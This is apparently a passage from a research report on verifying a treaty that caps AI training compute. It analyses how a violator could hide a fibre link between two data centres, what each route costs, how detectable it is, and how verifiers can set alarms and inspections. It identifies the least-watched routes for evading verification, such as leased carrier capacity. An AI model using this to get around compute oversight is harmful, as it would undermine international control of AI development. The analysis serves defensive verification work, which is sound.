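The verifier can shorten the list by focusing on pairs of sites with the same owner. If the 50 sites belong to ten companies with five sites each, only 100 pairs have a common owner, and these would produce about ten false alarms. But a state could link sites that belong to different companies, so the other pairs would still need some attention. Many alarms would also share a cause. An unexplained port at one site makes all 49 pairs that include that site more suspicious, but inspectors need to examine the port only once.

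### Where should the alarm be set?

Most signals vary in strength, so someone has to decide how strong a signal must be to count as an alarm. *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger, 1991) uses the example of a treaty that limits underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Seismic estimates of a test's size are uncertain, so the inspecting country has to choose a threshold above which it will challenge a test. With a lower threshold, it catches more violations but also challenges more lawful tests.

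Equipment tracking would need a similar threshold. Suppose the verifier counts the long-distance transceivers that a site has bought but cannot account for. An alarm set at two would detect even the 1.6 Tbit/s link, which needs two at each site, but ordinary spares would often cause false alarms. Raising the threshold to 40, the number the 32 Tbit/s link needs at each site, would make false alarms rare but miss any much smaller link. O'Neill plots this trade-off as a curve, with the false-alarm rate on one axis and the detection rate on the other. Changing the threshold moves the verifier along the curve. To detect more links without more false alarms, the verifier needs better evidence, which shifts the curve.

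Whether an alarm justifies action depends on the prior and on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If missing a link is ten times as bad as making a needless challenge inspection, the verifier should inspect whenever the probability of a link exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%. An alarm therefore justifies an inspection if the prior is 5%, because it raises the probability to 25%, but not if the prior is 1%, because the probability then rises only to 6%. A public accusation requires a higher probability. If a false accusation is four times as bad as failing to make a true one, the probability must be at least 80%, and no alarm in the table raises it that far.

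This is a good reason to have several responses available. Baker and colleagues suggest a graduated series of responses to ambiguous findings, starting with requests for clarification and focused investigations, then moving to more intrusive checks, temporary pauses of computing clusters and partial penalties. A 25% chance of a link is more than enough to justify the milder responses. One clean inspection would not rule out a link. If inspectors find 70% of the links they look for, an inspection that finds nothing lowers the probability from 25% to 9%, which is still higher than before the alarm.

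Better verification may lead the other side to cheat less, which can make an alarm harder to interpret. In O'Neill's example, an improved test raises the detection rate from 30% to 76% and cuts the false-alarm rate from 20% to 10%. Cheating becomes so much rarer that the probability of guilt after an alarm falls from 63% to 50%. The inspecting government is still better off, since it faces far fewer violations. The share of alarms that turn out to be false is therefore a poor measure of a verification system.

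### Waiting for a second signal

A natural way to cut false alarms is to act only when at least two of the five sources agree. For existing fibre, assuming independence, the effect is large in both directions:

| Existing fibre (all figures illustrative) | Any one signal | At least two signals |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an alarm if there is a link | 61% | 19% |
| Chance of an alarm if there is no link | 9.6% | 0.4% |
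| False alarms from 1,225 innocent pairs in two years | 118 | 5 |
| Probability of a link after an alarm (prior 5%) | 25% | 72% |
| Probability of a link with no alarm (prior 5%) | 2.2% | 4.1% |

The two-signal rule makes alarms much more convincing, but it misses four in five undeclared links, so passing barely reduces suspicion of a pair of sites. The rule works worst against careful violators, who matter most and would set off two signals only 1.3% of the time.

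The drop in false alarms may also be smaller than the table shows, because innocent signals tend to occur together. A new backup cable could produce a permit, a trench, a delivery of transceivers and a new port. Suppose half of each source's false alarms come from projects like this, which set off all five sources at once. The false-alarm rate for two signals then rises from 0.4% to 1.1%, and the chance that an alarm reflects a real link falls from 72% to 47%. Agreement between sources is stronger evidence when no single innocent event could explain it all.

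What an alarm shows also depends on how many signals the verifier could choose from. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, considers a system that watches 1,000 indicators per person, each with a 0.5% chance of matching an innocent person. The chance that an innocent person matches 15 particular indicators is about 3 in 10³⁵. But if matching any 15 is enough to be flagged, the system flags about 226 people in a city of a million innocent people.

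Having only five sources does not avoid this, because each one contains many separate items, such as permits, shipments and ports. A verifier that watched 100 items per pair, each with a 1% chance of looking odd, would find two or more odd ones in 26% of innocent pairs. It should therefore decide which combinations count as an alarm before it looks at the data.

### The growing background of lawful fibre

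The 2% false-alarm rate is unlikely to stay constant, because companies are quickly laying fibre between data centres. The Fiber Broadband Association's *The Underappreciated Need to Enable AI and Data Center Growth* (2025) forecasts that American long-haul routes will grow from 95,000 miles in 2024 to 187,000 miles in 2029 (about 153,000 to 301,000 km). The association is a trade group that wants easier permits, and it acknowledges that exact data for its model do not exist. But actual construction also suggests rapid growth. Data Center Frontier's *Zayo, NVIDIA Build the Long-Haul Backbone for Distributed AI* describes an 8,000-mile programme by the carrier Zayo, with six new long-haul routes and extra fibre along ten existing ones. Zayo's customers bought twice as much long-haul dark fibre in 2025 as in 2024.

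Much of this construction looks like the work a violator would need. About 77,000 of the 92,000 new miles in the forecast would connect 573 new data centres to nearby network access points. A violator using dark fibre may have to dig only that last stretch, so its trench would be one of many. According to the Fiber Broadband Association, large operators want three or four separate routes out of each site, preferably with a fairly direct one to another data centre for backups. New cables often hold 864 or 1,728 strands, and a hidden link might need only two. The association also estimates that about 60% of existing long-haul conduit is empty.

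Even a cable meant for joint training may be lawful, since a per-site cap would presumably still allow some declared links, for example between sites that together stay under the limit. NVIDIA sells networking equipment that lets data centres hundreds of kilometres apart work as one. An unusual cable is becoming a weak clue to a violation, though it would have been a fairly good one when few data centres were directly connected.

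If the growth of lawful fibre doubled each source's false-alarm rate to 4%, the combined rate would rise from 9.6% to 18%, and an alarm would raise a 5% prior to 15% instead of 25%. This would happen even if the verifier's equipment and the violator's behaviour stayed the same. Pollanen describes a similar decline in systems that keep a fixed threshold while collecting more data. In one example, a border-security system whose number of indicators grows by 50% each year becomes unreliable after about four years. A verifier would have to keep measuring its false-alarm rates and adjust its thresholds as networks grow.

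### What a register changes

If operators must declare every link between AI sites, the verifier can check whether a cable is listed instead of judging whether it looks unusual. Suppose 40% of innocent pairs of sites under one owner have a direct cable. Finding a cable then has a likelihood ratio of at most 2.5, which raises a 5% prior probability of a violation to at most 12%. If only 1% of innocent pairs have a cable left unlisted by mistake, finding an unlisted cable has a ratio of up to 100 and raises the probability to as much as 84%. If 5% had one, the figure would be at most 51%. Lawful construction can grow without weakening this evidence, provided that operators keep the register accurate.

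Fetter and Garwin (1989), in *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements*, note that a complete ban on a weapon is easier to verify than a numerical limit because a single sighting of the weapon proves a violation. They propose attaching a hard-to-forge tag to every permitted weapon, which turns a limit on numbers into a ban on untagged weapons.

Fetter and Garwin (1990), in *Tags*, calculate the benefit of tagging tanks when 20,000 are permitted at 50 sites and a cheater has added another 10%. If the tanks carry only painted numbers, which the cheater can copy, inspectors must find two tanks with the same number. Inspectors who visited two sites each week and checked a tenth of the tanks there would need a year to have a 50% chance of finding such a pair. With tags that nobody can copy, one inspection at one site has a 98% chance of exposing the violation. Similarly,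 with a register of links, an inspector could establish a violation by finding one unlisted strand in use at one site, without proving that two sites trained the same model.

The register needs precise rules to work this well. Fetter and Garwin note that tags cannot fix a vague definition, since an armed man without a tag may turn out to be a police officer. An operator could similarly call an unlisted fibre an alarm line or a carrier's spare. A new cable could also be lawfully missing from the register for up to three months under MIRI's draft treaty, which requires updates at least every 90 days. Requiring operators to register a link before they switch it on would close that gap.

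Fetter and Garwin also warn that frequent false alarms provide cover for cheating, and that a country might cause them on purpose before it cheats. An operator could do this by leaving harmless cables off the list until inspectors stopped treating omissions as serious. Penalties for careless paperwork would therefore help keep omissions useful as evidence.

A register makes finding hidden fibre more valuable, but not easier. The chance of finding it still depends on inspections and the other sources. A register also doesn't help detect updates sent over internet connections that both sites have declared, because every cable an inspector finds would then be on the list.

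## What does it cost in money and time to hide the link?

A new cable between the two sites 100 km apart would cost about $6 million and take about a year to permit and build. Leasing existing fibre might cost $50,000 a year, and a carrier can sometimes deliver a smaller connection within a month. These sums are small for a company that can afford two large AI sites. It would care more about the wait, the computing power it loses if it settles for a small link, and how many people learn about the link.

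Almost all the published prices and delays are American, and they apply to customers who weren't hiding the link. A violator might have to pay extra to keep it secret, but a state that runs its own permit office and carrier might wait much less.

### A new cable

Epoch AI estimates that underground installation costs about $53,000 per km and that the cable for its 120-pair design costs up to $6,700 per km, for a total of about $6 million over 100 km. At $12 million per megawatt, a one-gigawatt data centre costs $12 billion excluding chips, so the link would add 0.05%. The installation figure comes from a 2023 survey. The Fiber Broadband Association (2026) reports a median of $18 per foot, or about $59,000 per km, which raises the total by roughly $0.6 million. Burying the cable directly, without conduit, is about 40% cheaper.

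A smaller link needs a trench just as long, and labour makes up 72% of the cost of underground construction. By Epoch AI's figures, each fibre pair costs about $57 per km, so cutting 120 pairs to one saves less than $0.7 million over the whole route. Amplifiers, which boost the light along the route, would add $50,000 to $100,000. The cost of transceivers depends more on capacity. At an illustrative $20,000 each, the 80 transceivers for a 32 Tbit/s link would cost $1.6 million, and the four for a 1.6 Tbit/s link would cost $80,000.

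Landowners may also charge rent. The State of Maryland's *Fiber Optics Resource Sharing Standard Pricing Schedule* (2023) sets a yearly rate of $3.50 per foot for a 432-strand cable on state property, with a minimum of $0.50 per foot for smaller ones. A 100 km cable would therefore cost between $160,000 and $1.1 million a year. The MBTA (2026), Boston's public transport authority, charges $3.17 per foot a year for a cable of up to 216 strands between the region's two ring roads, or about $1 million a year for 100 km. It also charges a plan review fee on every application, so its staff will have looked at the route.

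Burying fibre is slow but takes few people. According to POTs and PANs' *Rising Costs of Broadband Construction* (2026), a crew of three can bury about 1,000 feet (300 m) a day, and a crew of seven only 1,585 feet. One crew of three would need 328 working days to bury 100 km. Four such crews, or twelve people, could finish in about four months, which is the digging time assumed in the earlier illustration.

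Getting permission may take longer than the digging. According to the Kansas Department of Commerce's *Dont Let Your Row Become a Woe* (2024), a permit takes 30 to 60 days for a cable that crosses a right of way, such as a road, and 6 to 9 months for one that runs along it. *Build America* (2026), a rule proposal from the FCC, the American communications regulator, gives examples of slow and fast permitting. The fibre company Crown Castle told the FCC that Los Angeles takes nine months on average to permit underground fibre, and T-Mobile described a city in Ohio where 70 people in 13 departments review each application. Leawood, Kansas, however, processes complete applications in one or two business days. Some permits expire after 90 days, so the builder needs crews ready when permission comes.

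The companies that complain of delays want the FCC to impose a deadline, and some local governments dispute their accounts, so typical waits may be shorter than these examples suggest. The FCC proposes to presume that a local government has broken the law if it takes more than 120 days. Such a rule would shorten the wait for both lawful builders and violators.

A single railway on the route could delay the link by more than a year. Fierce Network's *Staggering railroad permit costs are still a big problem* quotes a lawyer for the network company Conterra as saying that railway companies can take 12 to 15 months just to respond. Another company, Uniti, received estimates of $70,000 and $110,000 for two crossings. Those fees are tolerable for a $6 million cable, but a 15-month wait would use up most of the two-year period in the running case.

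The builder could instead hang the cable on existing poles. At $8 per foot, 100 km would cost about $2.6 million, and one crew of six could finish in 82 working days. But companies that already have lines on the poles get 90 days to review the request and another 90 days to move their equipment, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Permitting Delays Remain Top Broadband Deployment Obstacle*. Those companies would all know about the cable, which would hang in plain view for as long as it was in use.

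Permits would take 6 to 9 months and digging would take 4, so a buried link would be ready 10 to 13 months after the first permit application. The builder can dig some stretches while waiting for permits on others, but the link can't carry data until all the stretches are connected.

### Fibre that is already in the ground

Private leases of dark fibre are usually confidential, according to a witness cited in the Nebraska Public Service Commission's *Order Adopting Safe Harbor Market Rates for Dark Fiber Leases* (2023), so the best public prices come from government bodies. Nebraska's order sets a range of acceptable rates for public owners, while the Vermont Department of Public Service, the State of Maryland and Kane County (2025), near Chicago, publish price lists. The table applies their rates to one fibre pair over 100 km, though possibly none of them owns a suitable route that long.

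| Owner or regulator | Published rate | One pair over 100 km, per year |
|---|---|---|
| State of Maryland | $150 per strand-mile a year, plus $250 per mile for maintenance | $34,000 |
| Vermont Department of Public Service, three-year lease | $25 per strand-mile a month | $37,000 |
| Nebraska Public Service Commission, typical ten-year rural lease | $32.50 per strand-mile a month | $48,000 |
| Kane County, four-year licence | About $1,040 per mile a year, plus $1,000 for administration | $65,000 |
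| Nebraska Public Service Commission, top of the permitted range | $200 per strand-mile a month | $298,000 |

Even at the highest rate, leasing one pair for a year costs about a twentieth of the price of a new cable. If each pair carries no more than the commercial system described earlier, a 32 Tbit/s link might need two to four pairs, and the lease would cost two to four times as much.

Fibre owners prefer long commitments. Leases in Nebraska generally run three to ten years, and the state's public power district told the regulator that a one-year agreement costs about $1,380 per mile a year, compared with $425 for a ten-year one. A violator that wanted the fibre for two years would probably have to pay for time it did not need or accept a higher rate. It could also buy a long-term right of use. The City of Centennial's *Centennial FiberWorks Schedule of Rates* (2021) offers a 20-year right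 for $2,750 per pair per mile, with a minimum of 12 strands. That minimum would cost about $1 million over 100 km, a sixth of the price of digging.

Whether suitable fibre exists depends on where the sites are. Kane County licenses its fibre in 13 fixed segments, the longest 17.8 miles (29 km), and a customer must take whole segments. A 100 km route pieced together this way could involve several owners and contracts. But AI sites about this far apart often belong to the same operator and already have fibre between them. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2024) describes a group of Google sites around Omaha that are about 15 miles (24 km) apart, with another in Lincoln, about 50 miles (80 km) away. Google was upgrading the group with high-bandwidth fibre. Such an operator might have spare strands and need no lease.

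Connecting the sites to leased fibre can cost more than leasing the fibre itself. Suppose the leased fibre passes 5 km from each site. Digging those 10 km would cost about $590,000, many times a typical year's lease, and would take a crew of three about 33 working days. The verifier can also watch these end sections more easily than the rest of the route.

Fibre owners publish prices more readily than delivery times, so the wait has to be estimated by adding up the stages. In Nebraska, a fibre lease from a public owner takes effect 14 days after the regulator publishes it, unless somebody protests. Adding 30 to 60 days for a road crossing and 33 working days for the last stretch gives three to four months. If the fibre already reaches both buildings, a few weeks might be enough. Lightpath, a fibre company, warns that fibre and equipment together can take more than a year of an AI campus's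 construction schedule. That may overstate the wait for a hidden link, because Lightpath benefits from early orders and a hidden link needs little equipment, some of which the operator may already have as spares.

The records a fibre lease leaves depend on who owns the fibre. Public owners in Nebraska must file their leases, and the regulator publishes the rates. Applicants must also supply maps of the area the lease will serve, though they may ask for the map data to be kept confidential. These owners may lease only to telecom carriers and internet providers, so an AI company could not sign a lease directly. A private lease produces none of these public records, but any owner will know which strands it has leased and to whom. In Kane County, only the county's contractor may open the vaults, splice the fibre or test it, so the contractor's technicians would know how the strands connect.

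A request for fibre would attract little attention by itself. RCR Wireless quotes Bill Long of the network company Zayo as saying that the standard dark fibre order was 8 to 12 strands until AI customers began asking for 144 or 432. Fierce Network's *Zayo confirms Nvidia as its new 'monster' customer* reports that NVIDIA is the lead customer for Zayo's long-haul building programme. Large cloud companies and carriers account for 95% of long-haul fibre purchases from Zayo, according to Data Center Frontier, so the operator of two large AI sites is likely to be the kind of customer Zayo expects. If the operator leased the fibre through an obscure company to hide its name, that company could attract more attention than the operator would.

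### What a carrier charges, and what it learns

Carriers sell wavelength services, in which the customer rents a channel of light between two addresses and the carrier runs the fibre and most of the equipment. Using a broker's data, Farabashi (2026), in *Ethernet Private Line Pricing*, reports median US quotes of $1,385 a month for 10 Gbit/s and $2,050 for 100 Gbit/s. Nine in ten quotes for 100 Gbit/s were below about $3,900. Most quotes were for regional circuits with a data centre at one or both ends, so the prices should apply fairly well to the running case.

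Schult (2026) reports in *400G* that carriers charge 2.2 to 3.5 times as much for 400 Gbit/s as for 100 Gbit/s on land routes. Multiplying the median US price for 100 Gbit/s by these figures gives $4,500 to $7,200 a month. This estimate is rough because Schult's multiples come from major international routes. According to IEEE ComSoc's *KT’s 800 Gbps “AI-Dedicated Lines” for AI Data-Center Interconnects*, the Korean carrier KT launched 400 and 800 Gbit/s lines for AI data centres in October 2026 but has not published their prices.

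The capacity of the link therefore matters much more on this route than on the other two:

- At 0.1 Gbit/s, the sites might need nothing beyond their existing internet connections.
- At 16 Gbit/s, one 100 Gbit/s circuit would cost about $49,000 over two years.
- At 1.6 Tbit/s, four 400 Gbit/s circuits would cost $430,000 to $690,000.
- At 32 Tbit/s, 80 such circuits would cost $9 million to $14 million, more than a new cable.

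Schult notes that all but the very largest users still normally lease wavelengths, while the largest may find it cheaper to own fibre. A violator that wanted 32 Tbit/s would probably also find owning cheaper, and an order for 80 leased circuits would be hard to pass off as routine.

At these prices, a violator could stay below the 25 Gbit/s threshold in MIRI's draft treaty for little extra money. Two 10 Gbit/s circuits, with a combined capacity of 20 Gbit/s, could carry the 16 Gbit/s that the sites need if they exchange updates every 100 steps. They would cost about $720 a month more than a single 100 Gbit/s circuit, which would exceed the threshold. The threshold would still limit how often the sites could exchange updates.

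Delivery can be quick where the carrier has prepared a route. Lumen, an American carrier, says that customers can wait months for ordinary wavelength services. Its *Power Your Data Movement with Confidence* offers delivery in 20 business days, but only on fixed routes in 30 large metropolitan markets. Lumen's *Wavelength RapidRoutes* advertises 100 Gbit/s in as few as 10 business days. A site outside the 30 markets may have to wait much longer. Farabashi adds that many regional carriers do not yet sell 400 Gbit/s, and that a building beyond the carrier's network may need new construction, which again requires a trench and permits.

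To provide the circuit, the carrier has to know both addresses, the capacity, the start date and who pays. KT also designs the route and equipment around each customer's data centres, and Lumen offers end-to-end performance measurements. Encryption would hide the contents of the updates but not the existence of a private connection between two AI sites, which is the main thing the verifier wants to know. Most contracts for such circuits run for 36 months, so the bills and records would probably outlast the two-year period.

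The carrier's staff might guess what the circuit is for, since IEEE ComSoc lists synchronising GPU clusters among the uses of KT's service. But they would have no particular reason to suspect a violation, because they would not know what the operator had declared. The verifier cannot get this evidence unless the agreement obliges carriers to report circuits between AI sites.

The provider learns much less when updates travel over the sites' ordinary internet connections, because the operator does not order a circuit between the two sites.

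### How many people would know?

There seems to be no published head count for such an operation, so the figures here are illustrative. The people who matter most are those who know both that the sites train one model and that the operator has not declared the link. They would include some training engineers, the managers who approved the plan and whoever prepares the false declaration. Suppose there are 20 of them. The number would be about the same for all three routes.

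Many more people might handle part of the link without knowing its purpose. For a new cable, they would include the twelve diggers, the suppliers, the landowners, and the permit staff in every district on the route, perhaps 100 people. Leased fibre might involve ten, mostly the owner's office staff and a splicing crew, and carrier capacity might involve about the same number. These people are unlikely to report a violation because they don't know about it. But they could answer an inspector's questions truthfully, and a violator could not easily ask them to lie without revealing the secret.

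If each of the 20 insiders has a 1% chance of talking in any year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one talks within two years is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or 33%. With 40 insiders, it is 55%. If a slow route requires the same 20 people to keep the secret for a third year while they wait for permits and construction, the chance rises from 33% to 45%.

Buying insiders' loyalty could also cost far more than the new cable. Paying each of 20 insiders an extra $1 million a year for two years would cost $40 million, nearly seven times as much. But using two existing sites avoids most of the hiring that Rahman expects of a scattered operation, so the violator's advantage over such an operation is probably more in hiring fewer people than in spending less.

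| | New cable | Existing conduit or dark fibre | Carrier capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price over two years, without transceivers | $6–8 million | $0.07–1.2 million for one pair | $0.05 million at 16 Gbit/s; $9–14 million at 32 Tbit/s |
| Time before use | 10–13 months; longer with a railway crossing | A few weeks to four months | 2–4 weeks on prepared routes; months elsewhere |
| Outsiders who handle part of the link (illustrative) | About 100 | About 10 | About 10 |
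| Main traces | Permits, land rent, a trench | A lease, visits to vaults, digging near the sites | An order with both addresses, bills, performance records |

The new cable takes the longest, involves the most outsiders, and costs the most for all but the largest links. It makes sense mainly for a violator that has no fibre nearby or can present the cable as something else. In the earlier illustration, it also had the highest chance of producing a cue. More expensive routes do not seem to be harder to find in general.

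### What a year's delay is worth

The operator can keep using both sites lawfully while it waits, so the delay does not leave billions of dollars' worth of chips idle, but it does postpone the advantage the link was meant to provide.

Rahman's figures allow a rough estimate of that advantage. Rahman assumes that under a strict treaty, better software would still make training 50% more efficient each year. If two linked sites do the work of 1.6 sites, as in the earlier example, the link is worth about 14 months of software progress to an operator that would otherwise be stuck at the cap. After waiting a year for a cable, the operator would still gain this lead but would have only half of a two-year period in which to use it. In today's unregulated conditions, Rahman estimates that software makes training three times as efficient each year, so the same link would be worth only about five months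 of progress and a year of permits and digging would be much harder to justify.

Delay therefore favours leased fibre and carrier capacity. It also gives the verifier a reason to consider procedural rules as well as sensors. For instance, operators could be required to notify the verifier 90 days before connecting any new fibre to an AI site. This would be a small burden for a lawful operator that planned ahead, but a violator would have to declare the connection or hide it from the outset.

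### The price of a slower link

A violator can avoid most of the traces by accepting less capacity, but it then loses some of the computing power that it linked the sites to gain. Rahman simulated the cheapest hardware that could complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations at different connection speeds:

| Connection speed at each site | Number of sites | Cost of hardware | Efficiency of distributed training |
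|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 16 | $12.9 million | 82% |
| 300 Mbit/s | 23 | $18.6 million | 54% |
| 100 Mbit/s | 34 | $30.7 million | 37% |
| 30 Mbit/s | 168 | $118.6 million | 15% |
| 10 Mbit/s | 3,082 | $2.79 billion | 42% |

Cutting the speed from 1 Gbit/s to 100 Mbit/s multiplies the cost by 2.4, and cutting it again to 10 Mbit/s multiplies the cost by another 91. Efficiency recovers in the last row because the simulated developer switches to splitting each copy of the model between two sites, but most of the hardware is then wasted in another way, because the chips must spend nearly all their time waiting for data. If they worked as steadily as they do at 100 Mbit/s, the 3,082 sites could complete about 100 such runs in the same time.

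The simulation shows how costs rise as links slow down, but it covers many small unregistered sites, each with the computing power of at most 16 H100s, so it does not estimate the cost of a link between two large sites. Small sites have too little memory for the largest models, and averaging dozens of separately trained copies wastes a lot of work. Two large sites can each hold a full copy of a big model and need to average only two copies. The steep rise in cost should therefore come at a different link speed for them, but nobody has published a simulation that shows what that speed is.

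Rahman's developer makes up for a slow connection by buying more chips, but an operator with both sites at the cap cannot do that without a further violation, so it must accept a longer run or a worse model. A run that would take 100 days at full efficiency takes 125 at 80%. The extra 25 days give the verifier more time to notice the run and insiders more time to reveal it.

The wasted computing is worth far more than the fibre. Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design includes about $90 billion for buildings and $150 billion for servers, or $24 billion per gigawatt, so two one-gigawatt sites would cost $48 billion. Losing 20% of their work is like leaving $9.6 billion of that investment idle for the length of the run. Even a 1% loss is equivalent to $480 million, or 80 times the price of a new cable.

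However, reducing the link's capacity does not reduce the usable computing power in proportion. At 1.6 Tbit/s, a twentieth of the largest link considered for the running case, the sites can still exchange full updates at every step, with each update arriving one step late. If this delay does little harm to training, a violator could keep most of the computing power using one leased pair and four transceivers. This setup is probably the most troublesome for a verifier, because it is cheap, fairly quick to set up, involves few outsiders and sacrifices little computing power. With a slower link, the violator would start to lose a significant amount of computing power.

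The verifier could therefore do more by closing off fast links than by making fibre expensive. Doubling the price of dark fibre would add perhaps $50,000 a year to the violator's costs. If lease reporting, port inspections and carrier records made it too risky to use anything faster than an ordinary internet connection, the violator could still train across both sites, but could lose computing power worth billions of dollars.

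## How likely must detection be to deter a violator?

Detection can deter a violator without being certain, as long as it is likely enough that the violator expects to lose more by cheating than it gains. In the running case, the illustrative chance of confirmed detection within two years was 47% for a new cable, 34% for existing fibre and 22% for carrier capacity. Whether any of these is high enough depends on how much the violator could gain or lose.

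### The break-even chance

Let G be the violator's gain if nobody finds the link, L its loss if the verifier confirms the link, and p the chance of confirmed detection. Compared with obeying the agreement, the violator can expect

(1 − p) × G − p × L

This is negative, so cheating does not pay, when

p > G ÷ (G + L)

The threshold is 50% if the gain and the loss are equal, and 25% if the loss is three times the gain. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) derives an equivalent condition for arms-control treaties in general.

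The same formula shows how large the loss must be for a given chance of detection. At 47%, a loss of 1.1 times the gain is enough. At 34% it must be 1.9 times the gain, and at 22% about 3.6 times. For the careful violator on existing fibre, whose chance of confirmed detection was only 8%, the loss would have to be about 11 times the gain. (These figures are illustrative, as are the gains, losses and rates in the examples that follow.)

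Hiding the link also has a cost, c, which the violator pays whether or not the verifier finds anything. This lowers the threshold to (G − c) ÷ (G + L). If the gain is worth $1 billion and the loss $3 billion, a $6 million cable lowers the threshold only from 25% to 24.85%, while the computing lost to a slow link lowers it by much more.

False accusations raise the threshold, since they make obeying the agreement less attractive. Avenhaus includes them by assuming that an innocent state has a chance α of a false alarm and loses F if one occurs. The threshold becomes (G + αF) ÷ (G + L). If the loss L is three times the gain G, α is 9.6% and F equals G, the threshold rises from 25% to 27%. A false alarm that led only to an extra inspection would do far less harm than that, so the effect should usually be small.

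### The violator picks the route

The three routes also differ in what they are worth, because the violator might wait a year for a new cable, four months for existing fibre and one month for carrier capacity. Suppose the gain is proportional to the months of use, and the loss is twice the gain from a full two years:

| Route (all figures illustrative) | Gain, as a share of two full years | Threshold | Chance of confirmed detection | Does cheating pay? |
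|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cable | 50% | 20% | 47% | No |
| Existing conduit or dark fibre | 83% | 29% | 34% | No, but only just |
| Carrier capacity | 96% | 32% | 22% | Yes |

The verifier has deterred the violator from using two of the three routes, but the violator can still use the third. Heasler, Wood and Reichmuth (2007), in *Game Theoretic Evaluation of Threat Detection Problems*, describe the same difficulty in screening for hidden weapons. The adversary controls what the threat looks like, so it is hard to choose one reference threat to test a detector against.

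Suppose the verifier raises the chance that imagery reveals a new cable from 40% to 80%. The chance of confirmed detection on that route rises from 47% to 53%, but a violator that buys carrier capacity is no more likely to be detected than before. Suppose instead that carriers had to report circuits between AI sites, and that this raised the chance of a cue from records on the carrier route from 5% to 50%. The chance of confirmed detection on that route would rise from 22% to 38%. A violator would then no longer expect to gain from cheating on any route, though the margin would be narrowest for existing fibre.

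Monitoring the chips' work avoids this problem because it applies whichever route the violator uses. With the 20% chance of a cue assumed earlier, it would raise the chance of confirmed detection for carrier capacity from 22% to 29%, which is still short of the 32% threshold.

The argument assumes that the violator knows roughly how closely the verifier watches each route. A violator that misjudges this, or that already owns spare fibre, may not choose the least-watched route, but the verifier cannot count on that.

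### Inspection games

An inspection game is a mathematical model of a contest between an inspector with limited resources and somebody who may break a rule. Avenhaus illustrates it with ticket checks on Munich's public transport. A passenger without a ticket saves the fare if no inspector comes and pays a fine if one does. Dodging the fare costs more on average than buying a ticket when the chance of a check exceeds the fare divided by the fine. With a €3 fare and a €60 fine, the threshold is 5%.

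The usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own. In the ticket game, checks waste money if everybody pays, but if the checks stop, nobody has a reason to pay. In equilibrium, inspectors therefore check at random and some passengers dodge the fare. In theory, the fines then just cover the cost of the checks. A Munich newspaper reported in 1997 that they covered only about half of that cost. Avenhaus suggests that habitual dodgers had learned to recognise the inspectors, so the checks were not really random.

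A treaty verifier that decides each time whether to inspect has a similar problem. If it expects compliance and wants to avoid false alarms, it will be tempted not to inspect, and the other state can exploit this. Avenhaus shows that the verifier can do better by always inspecting, setting its alarm just sensitive enough to make the other state comply, and credibly announcing that sensitivity in advance. This is an argument for writing the inspection programme and budget for AI sites into the agreement instead of deciding on them every year.

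Deterrence is also harder when the number of inspections is limited. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) analyses an inspector who has fewer inspections than periods in which a violation could occur, and an opponent who counts the visits. If the inspector can commit to a random schedule, the opponent obeys the rules as long as any inspections remain. A verifier with a yearly quota of challenge inspections would therefore be unwise to use the last one early in the year.

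Other models divide inspection effort among places. In *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort*, Avenhaus and Kilgour (2003) ask how an inspector should share a fixed amount of staff, equipment or time among several inspected parties, and how much is needed to deter them all. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Nuclear Safeguards Selection and Optimization* (2016) does this for nuclear plants. It simulates ways of cheating at a uranium enrichment plant and calculates the chance of detection for each pairing of an inspection plan with a cheating plan. It then weights the result by the quantity and quality of the material the cheater would get. For a hidden link, the equivalent weight would be the extra training the link makes possible.

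### Formal acquisition path analysis

Formal acquisition path analysis uses calculation to study a state's possible routes to weapons material. In Listner and colleagues' version, analysts draw a network whose points are forms of nuclear material and whose lines are processes that turn one form into another. The state can carry out a process by diverting declared material, misusing a declared plant, importing in secret or building a secret plant. Experts grade each process from 0 (very attractive) to 3 (very unattractive) for technical difficulty, time and cost, then average the three grades.

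Software then lists every path to weapons material and adds up the grades along each one to get its length. The shortest path is the easiest. The value to the state of succeeding along any path is the shortest path's length divided by that path's length, so a path twice as long as the shortest is worth half as much. The software keeps unattractive paths in the list because a state may prefer one if inspectors neglect it.

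The last step is an inspection game in which the state either complies or chooses a path, and the inspectorate chooses a combination of measures. Each measure has a cost and a chance of missing each process. Solving the game for a range of budgets gives the cheapest combination that achieves a chosen level of effectiveness. *Formalizing Acquisition Path Analysis for the IAEA's State-Level Concept* (Niemeyer, Listner and colleagues, 2015) tried the method on a hypothetical state, using a spreadsheet of the state's capabilities and a program that ranked the paths.

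The network for a hidden link would be much smaller, since both ends are known and there are only three routes. Its steps would be obtaining the fibre or service, connecting it to the buildings, and training across it. Verifiers could use the result to compare measures such as a satellite contract and a carrier reporting rule, which is hard when different departments assess them separately.

The expert grades are the weak point. Kim, Renda and Cojazzi (2016) reviewed proposed methods of path analysis and historical evidence, and found that estimates of how long a path would take can be very uncertain and biased. They also call replacing human judgement with algorithms contentious. Time estimates for a link could be just as unreliable, because one slow permit can add months. It would be safer to run the analysis with several sets of grades and favour measures that do well under most of them.

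### How much time does the verifier have?

For existing fibre, the chance of a cue over two years is 61%. At a constant monthly rate of discovery, the chance over six months is only 21%, so it matters how long the violator needs the link.

Rahman uses a formula from Epoch AI for how long a training run can last before a later one overtakes it:

T = 1 ÷ (g_H + g_S + g_I)

The three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware performance per dollar, software efficiency and spending, each expressed as the natural logarithm of its yearly multiple. At today's multiples of 1.37, 3 and 3.5, the rates add up to 2.67 and T is about 4.5 months. Under tight limits, Rahman assumes yearly growth of 6%, 50% and 3%, which makes T about two years, the period used in the running case.

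An agreement that slows progress therefore gives the verifier more time. How much this helps also depends on how quickly the verifier can act. Suppose the violator needs three months to set up a link over existing fibre, and the verifier needs two months after a cue to confirm the link and stop the training. A cue is then useful only if it comes at least two months before the run ends:

| Length of the training run (illustrative rates) | Time in which a cue would be useful | Chance of a useful cue | Chance of confirmed detection in time |
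|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months | 5.5 months | 19% | 11% |
| 12 months | 13 months | 40% | 22% |
| 24 months | 25 months | 62% | 35% |

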